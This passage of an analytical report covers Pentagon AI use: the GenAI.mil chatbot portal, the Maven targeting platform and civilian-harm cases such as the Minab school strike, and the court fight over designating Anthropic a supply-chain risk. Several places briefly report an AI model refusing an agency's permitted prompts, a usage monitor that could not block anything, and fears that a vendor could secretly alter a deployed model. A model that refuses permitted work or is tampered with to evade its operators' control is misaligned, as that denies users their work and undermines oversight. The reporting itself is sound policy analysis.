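The argument is weaker on the question Patt asked. A chatbot can write the staff officer's estimate, which a word processor only stores, and in writing it the chatbot selects which facts matter and how confident to sound. A browser is a closer comparison, since a search engine also ranks what the user sees. But search results lead to pages by identifiable authors, whom the reader can compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one finished answer.

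Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*, reported that in the portal's first days a user described to the chatbot a hypothetical second strike to kill two survivors of an attack on a boat. The chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal" and said that a service member would have to disobey it. The evidence is a screenshot from Reddit, although a military source reported a similar answer. The answer was probably sound, because the law of war protects shipwrecked survivors. Still, an office tool had given a legal judgement about lethal force in reply to a question that contained no secrets.

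The vendor influences such judgements, because it trains the model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain way. Michael has made this point too. In February he attacked Anthropic's document setting out Claude's values as an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws", according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he told CNBC in March that the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model". He added that Claude was "not just Outlook", which staff could delete from their desktops, but that remark was about how hard Claude was to remove.

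Michael could answer that Anthropic is a special case, but Google, OpenAI and xAI also shape their models in training. He could argue more convincingly that a vendor's preferences matter in combat and make little difference to a job description or a travel form. However, people also draft staff estimates on the portal. If a vendor's preferences can distort military judgement, the comparison with a browser doesn't fit that part of the portal's work.

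It is less clear how much a vendor can change a model after delivery. According to Tech Policy Press, government lawyers in the Anthropic case argued that developers keep "privileged access" because models need constant tuning. Anthropic denied that it could alter a deployed model at all. GenAI.mil offers models from three vendors, so a user who doubts Gemini's answer can put the same question to ChatGPT or Grok. That helps only when the user has doubts, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

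## Maven Smart System: a targeting tool that took on logistics and budgets

Maven Smart System, the Defense Department's main targeting software, puts imagery, intelligence and the positions of American forces on one map, where a user can spot an object and order a strike on it. Maven has expanded from targeting into transport and supply, and officials now want to add budget data. GenAI.mil has edged the other way, from office work towards military planning.

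### From drone video to a shared map

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, won approval by demonstrating a simple model. A start-up had charged $120,000 to train it to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Special operators in Somalia received the first software by the end of that year, found it useless and disconnected it. They later had some success with it. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage.

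Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir built a screen that showed the detections beside other information, and this became Maven Smart System. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. From 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the approximate locations of possible Russian targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

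Project Maven still produces image-recognition models, and their results appear in the Maven Smart System and on other platforms. Officials and reporters often call both the models and the Maven Smart System "Maven", so a claim about "Maven" may concern either or both.

### From a detection to a choice of weapon

Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now uses many more, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. One source might be a drone camera filming a truck that could be carrying a rocket launcher. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, marks the truck with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. A few clicks then add the truck to a target workflow, where its nomination as a target can begin. Stanley described this step as "left click, right click, left click" in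 a public demonstration in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

The user can compare the sighting with radar, intercepts and the locations of civilians and friendly forces. The platform then proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could attack the truck, and the user weighs time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. CSIS does not explain where lawyers and estimates of civilian harm enter this sequence, though doctrine requires both before a strike.

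| Step | What the user does | Software involved |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Checks the yellow boxes on video or satellite images | Computer vision |
| Background | Asks for a summary of reports, or for patterns in past detections | Language model |
| Nomination | Moves a confirmed detection into the target workflow | Ordinary software |
| Choice of weapon | Compares the assets that the platform has ranked | Ranking algorithm, sometimes with a language model proposing plans |
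| Strike and assessment | Sends the order and watches the sensor feeds | Ordinary software |

Language models were a late addition to the platform, which does not need them to find a truck in an image or sort aircraft by fuel. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that they can process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Palantir also offers Maven users document analysis, assistants and a way to build functions without writing code. Anthropic's Claude powered these features until the department began replacing it in 2026, after the contract dispute covered in the next section.

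Errors can still pass from one kind of software to another. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described military algorithms in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as "chained together", each with its own flaws. If the vision model labels several farm lorries as launchers, a language model that reads the labels may report a build-up of launchers, and the ranking algorithm will offer aircraft to attack them. Three steps that are each right 90 per cent of the time would all be right in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming their errors are independent and nobody catches them. The analyst's check is meant to catch such errors, so its quality matters more as the chain gets longer.

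Most of the published evidence on performance concerns speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. Accuracy figures are rarer and less favourable. Air Force Times cited Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven was about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts 84 per cent. Those data predate the war by two years, and CSIS says the platform has since improved dramatically but gives no newer accuracy figure.

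### A hundred thousand users and a budget line

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September. Between those dates, CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by taking a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. In May 2026, however, Stanley told Congress there were "over 50 thousand". He also spoke of a fourfold increase in users during the war, which cannot describe the whole platform if Mazol's January figure is right. He may have meant users in Central Command's region. None of these totals separates people who work on targets from people who look at a map or a shipping report.

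From 1 October, the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to personnel "at any echelon" of the commands its order covers, Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Marines may have accounts on each network they are cleared for. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that Maven has unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. Maven therefore runs on both sides of the classification boundary that keeps GenAI.mil away from most targeting. A supply clerk with no access to classified networks could learn the unclassified version of the platform that a targeting cell uses on a secret network.

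Palantir's first contract for the platform, signed in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years. A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg told officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record is an approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, so its funding is more secure from year to year. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

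Feinberg also moved responsibility for the platform from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Chief Digital and AI Office. That office already ran the War Data Platform and GenAI.mil. One organisation is now in charge of the data, the office chatbots and the targeting software, even if some separation remains between the systems.

### Cargo, cables and budgets

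The best-documented case of targeting software moving into administration comes from Transportation Command, which carries troops, cargo and patients for the rest of the armed forces. When the Iran war began, its leaders put data scientists on the operations centre floor. The team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to Ryan Samuelson, the command's data and AI chief (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Samuelson asked for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, and the team deployed them all in Maven.

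One tool summarised incoming State Department cables that affected bases or permission to fly over a country. Another produced the commander's morning summary of the past day, listing movements and late arrivals in about 15 seconds. That job had taken four or five people several hours. Those people may also have noticed when a figure looked odd, and Samuelson did not say who checks the summary now. A mistake about a late cargo flight is usually easy to fix, so this is a reasonable place to experiment. Some of the prototypes are still in use.

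Samuelson chose Maven because little else currently on the market could hold the data and the apps together securely. Palantir's software links each record to the thing it describes, such as an aircraft or a depot. A command that has already loaded its flight and cargo data for operational planning can therefore build a clerical tool on the same records with little extra work. Maven's spread into administration relied on its data platform and app-building tools and had little to do with its image-recognition models.

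CSIS describes another administrative use, a portal that handles requests to share intelligence with allies and includes a policy library run by a language model. Maven is also used for disaster relief, according to the Army War College's podcast War Room (2026).

There is much less evidence of Maven's use for readiness and budgets. Defense One listed both among its growing uses in September, but also reported that the department was still "working to include" them. Stanley described the aim, but not a budget office using the platform. He told Harper's conference that his office was good at tactical uses but "not good at" connecting supply chains and logistics back to procurement, which it would need to do to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. At 2.5 weapons per target, as in the earlier munitions example, striking 13,000 targets would use 32,500 weapons. Real targets vary too much for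 this to estimate what American forces fired, but it explains why officials who run a targeting system have become interested in purchasing.

Maven, which began as a targeting tool, is thus taking on munitions forecasting, a job the War Data Platform had already added to its accounting work. Maven has not taken on pay. Vincent includes troop records among the data it takes in, but none of the uses Stanley or Samuelson described involves correcting a soldier's allowance.

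Stanley said in March that Maven had replaced eight or nine older systems, and in September he put the number at "six, eight, ten". These were separate screens that analysts consulted side by side, moving detections between them by hand. The only one he has named is the Common Operations Picture, a map of friendly and enemy forces that European Command is replacing with a version of Maven. These are all operational systems, and the accounting, personnel and property systems remain in place and supply data to the platforms above them.

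### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Stanley has since credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 342 a day. On the first day, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before the platform existed.

The rate does not by itself prove that people approved targets carelessly. A cell of 20, the size in the exercises, with each person working eight hours, would have 160 hours a day for 342 targets, or 28 minutes per target to cover every step from detection to damage assessment. A staff of 200 would have more than four and a half hours per target. Stanley did not give the number of reviewers, and staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war. The number of reviewers and the extent of earlier vetting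 matter more than the total number of targets in judging whether review was adequate.

The total also doesn't show whether each object was what planners thought it was, whether the weapon hit it, or who else was there. Stanley did not separate targets that Maven found from those it only displayed or matched with a weapon, or say how many strikes would have happened without it. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, has counted more than 1,700 civilians killed in the war, about 15 per cent of them reportedly children, according to Vision of Humanity. Dividing the deaths by the targets would be misleading because the death count covers the whole war, including Israel's part, while the target count covers only American strikes.

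Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein was criticising the leaders, since the software was working as intended when it produced more targets.

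### Who drew up the target lists?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that people were responsible for the strike. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, which analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers review. On this account, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, and no algorithm is needed to nominate a naval base that has stood in the same place for twenty years.

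Other reports describe a larger role for AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck close to that number of targets that day, so the figure may come from a count of targets that Maven helped to strike rather than targets that Claude suggested.

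The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Analysts may have put a base on the list in 2010, and software may have ranked it first in 2026 and paired it with a missile. Albergotti himself reports that Maven can suggest targets and help to rank priorities. The claim that people drew up the lists is plausible for fixed sites, though it rests mostly on unnamed sources. Even if it is true, AI could still have influenced which sites American forces hit, in what order and how soon. The claim applies poorly to mobile launchers, because a list from 2010 could not give their locations in 2026.

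### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from at least 157 (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*) to 175 (Vision of Humanity), and most were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016.

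The Pentagon's preliminary investigation pointed to an American strike and an intelligence error on the target list, two people told the Washington Post in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the site. An analyst had flagged in 2019 that the site had changed, according to the Los Angeles Times, but The Decoder reports that the tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database.

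More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Investigators interviewed service members, but by July the Pentagon had not released the results and had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Woodcock and Dorsey wrote a few days later that the department had still made no official statement. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered side of Maven.

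If the account of the 2019 note is right, it supports the officials who want to join the department's data, because a shared platform could have shown a planner the warning. Albergotti's sources add that reviewers check targets in the last day or two and can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked in this case, so on this account AI was a safeguard that people may have failed to use.

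The same facts can also support a criticism of the platform, because software that gathers old classifications from many databases and quickly pairs them with weapons gives people less time to discover that a classification is out of date. This is the same problem as the stock counts in the War Data Platform, with far worse consequences. The problem would be much the same whether a person or a model had first entered the record. Lawfare likewise blames the department's practice rather than the presence of AI.

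### Two earlier strikes

In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's technology chief, said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first such public statement about particular American strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged a civilian death. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation with Airwars, identified a victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's part in the strikes.

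The other case concerns a detection model and dates from 2019, before the XVIII Airborne Corps had begun testing the platform for targeting. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes them as farm workers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The model correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was the judgement about who was in it, which a higher detection score would not have prevented.

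Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, similarly calls many claims about the effectiveness of military AI untested. Shabibi's headline makes a stronger claim. But a rise in deaths after the software arrived would not show that the software caused it, because the intensity of a campaign and the rules for strikes also affect the number of deaths.

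### One system for everyone

Officials argue that the old arrangement was dangerous. At the September conference, Stanley called the way the department had always worked "the most risky course of action". Analysts watched video for sixteen hours a day, grew tired and missed things. Cukor has said that his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. With one platform, a forward unit and the president can look at the same picture. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. In the same statement he also wrote "from days into seconds", presumably about different steps.

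Some of Maven's builders also argue that it can save civilians. An American strike in Kabul in 2021, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians, and one team member claimed that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim, though the general point is sound, because software that spots a child in a courtyard can save the child. But an armed force can also use faster analysis to attack more targets instead of checking each one for longer, and in Iran officials measured success by the number of targets.

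Critics doubt that a person who approves hundreds of suggestions is still judging them. An officer described the work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's report of "short-circuiting critical human review". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Users may also carry trust from routine work into targeting more easily in Maven than they would between separate systems, because the cargo summary and the target appear on the same screen. No study of Maven users has measured whether this happens.

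Responsibility for a mistake also becomes harder to trace as more people contribute to one picture. A wrong strike might begin with an old intelligence code, a vision model's mistaken label or a ranking that left out a better option, and each has a different owner. The commander who approves the strike remains responsible for it, but may have had no way to see the fault. Feinberg promised that the new budget status would bring "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", but these concern who runs the programme and would not settle who answers for a particular strike. Oversight from outside is also weak. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that senior legislators could not say how the military was using AI against Iran. A House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to target selection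 and mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

A single platform could in principle make it easier to establish who was responsible than eight separate screens did, because it can record which model marked an object, who accepted the label, what data they saw and how long they looked. Central Command's answer about the 2024 strikes suggests that the command either had no such record or had not consulted it.

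## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a vendor's limits tested in court

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let the American military use it for almost anything except fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that the company drop those two limits. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, and ordered Claude off all its networks, including those used for office work. A federal court in California set aside one version of the designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

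### What the terms allowed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the terms and other undisputed facts. As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

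None of the three sample tasks seems to cross either limit. Correcting pay and forecasting munitions plainly do not, and a model that proposes a target for a commander to approve is not an autonomous weapon. The policy's short phrases leave it unclear whether a system would count as one if an officer approved its targets so quickly that the approval meant little.

Anthropic's limits were written terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and it could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The company would presumably have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

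A civilian agency had more trouble with Anthropic's safeguards than the military did. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless.

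### Palantir and the operation in Venezuela

Claude was used for classified work largely through other companies' products. From March 2025 Anthropic supplied Claude Gov through partner platforms, and Palantir built Claude into the Maven targeting software. The partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy, so the two limits applied to the department partly through its own contractors.

The department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In June 2025 it joined in approving Claude for Level 4 and Level 5 cloud work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

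On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic filed media reports in court that said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion. Lin's ruling does not describe what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising reports to helping plan the raid.

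Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the courts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that he did not object to it. A question from one executive is weak evidence that a company would sabotage a military operation.

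### A dispute that began with the office portal

The argument over terms started with GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on it. The department told the company that it would first have to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Lin called the tone consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one.

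On 9 January 2026, the day Feinberg divided Advana, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The heading above the order called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The order made no exception for low-stakes work, so the clause would go into contracts for payroll assistants as well as weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential. The two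 threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Negotiations still continued for a few days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

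### Two laws, two designations

Hegseth made two designations on 3 March under separate laws, which is why two courts have ruled on what looks like one decision:

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
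| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, two to one |

On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. The order went well beyond Section 3252, which covers only national security systems.

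In the first rulings, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the Section 3252 designation and the two social media orders, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtained AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, under the two rulings, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could still use it, as could contractors in the rest of their business.

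### The California ruling

Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that an installed model is static and that the company cannot access it, and the government offered nothing in reply. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

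Justice Department lawyers fell back on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. At a hearing in July, they argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot examine them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. This is a serious technical point, since nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, but it applies to every vendor. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before approving it and decides when to install it, and the lawyers did not show that those tests would miss a planted fault.

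That left trust, and the memorandum tied its loss largely to Anthropic's public statements. The company's two limits had been in force for about two years, but department officials called them a security risk only after the dispute reached the press. Lin also pointed to the government's continuing discussions with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model, which made little sense if officials thought the company was a saboteur.

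The designation had procedural faults too. The law requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was reasonably available but discussed no alternatives. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

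Lin did not order the department to use Claude. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling protects a vendor from punishment for refusing a contract term, but it does not entitle the vendor to the contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

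### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate"

Under the 2018 act, a supply-chain risk exists if anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation and thereby "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave both verbs their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow it. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court.

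Under those definitions, the majority reasoned that a risk exists because Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it and declines to allow certain uses. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic repeated that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority's reply is compatible with Lin's finding that an installed model does not change. An armed force could keep an old copy indefinitely, but the copy would be outdated within months, so the force depends on its vendor for newer versions.

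The majority's reasoning still has a gap. Its argument about new versions concerns training, but Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. A company could write a limit into a contract without training it into a model, and it could train a model to refuse something the contract permits. Evidence that Anthropic planned to train the two limits into Claude would close the gap, but the government produced none in the California case.

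The two courts disagree less on free speech than they appear to. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it advocated AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that finding, since he told the company it could avoid designation by signing. However, government lawyers in California argued that the department feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have been enough. The refusal explains why the department stopped buying from Anthropic, but not the order that contractors stop all commerce with the company, which was before Lin but not Katsas. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower statute.

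The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. Anthropic received the formal determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after its date, according to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026). It then asked the department to reconsider, and Hegseth refused on 3 June. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic, having already lost its challenge, could not show that an earlier chance to object would have helped. Lin was less willing to assume this, because the original risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

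### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a word's meaning should be determined by the words around it. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering subversive acts by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

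Defenders of the majority can reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, which suggests that it knew how to require malice when it wanted to. The list also includes extracting data, which a supplier might do for ordinary commercial reasons. The question is close on the text alone.

Henderson's argument about consequences is harder to answer. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the choice "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Nearly every product limits what its buyer can do. A lorry maker that fits a speed limiter has skilfully arranged the lorry's operation and declines to allow higher speeds, so it would meet the definition. The Secretary would still have to identify a national security risk before excluding the lorry, but the definition would no longer do much to restrain him.

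Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The designation stands for now. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely rehear panel decisions.

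### How a dispute about two uses reached office work

In the September ruling, the majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and cost of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. A dispute about autonomous weapons and surveillance could therefore also end the model's use in travel claims, software development and contract summaries.

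The practical case for a clean break is reasonable. A large contractor might use Claude to write code, answer staff questions and summarise intelligence, and its subcontractors might do the same without telling anyone. The department would have to find each use, decide whether it was safe, and do this again whenever someone built a new tool. GenAI.mil's users made more than 100,000 agents in a few weeks, so such an inventory would quickly go out of date. Uses are also hard to separate, because code that a contractor writes with Claude on an office network may end up in a weapon.

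But the department had options between a complete ban and an inspection of every use. It already sorts its networks by the secrecy of the information they hold, so it could have removed Claude from classified networks and left it on unclassified ones. That division would have been crude, as the staff estimates on GenAI.mil show, but it would have roughly matched the danger that Michael described. People may die if a model stops working during an air defence operation, whereas a clerk in a pay office can look up an allowance by hand. Lin found no sign in the record that the department had considered any narrower measure.

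Like the department, Anthropic let the two uses decide everything else. In negotiations over an unclassified portal, it declined to join without its limits, though hardly anyone would have had reason to build an autonomous weapon there. Lin's account of the talks mentions no proposal from either side for separate terms for office work. Such terms might have failed anyway, because Hegseth's January order required the same clause in every contract and Anthropic did not want its name on a contract without the limits.

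Civilian agencies were affected within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator stopped using it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. None of these agencies had been involved in the dispute over military use. Lin's injunction lifted the general ban in March, and she later held that several of the orders were unlawful.

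In this case, a pay office and a targeting cell shared the vendor layer described earlier, so separate networks, data and applications could not protect either of them from the order.

### Who should set the limits?

The department mainly argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The principle is sound, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive.

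Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument in more practical terms for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael gave an example from December 2025, when he said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a vendor's permission. Anthropic meant the call as a way to relax a prohibition, and only for the two barred uses, but Michael understandably saw it as an "approval role" in operations.

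The argument is weaker as a reason for the designation. The department could protect its control over operations by buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The principle that officials should decide how to use their tools does not imply that a particular company must supply them.

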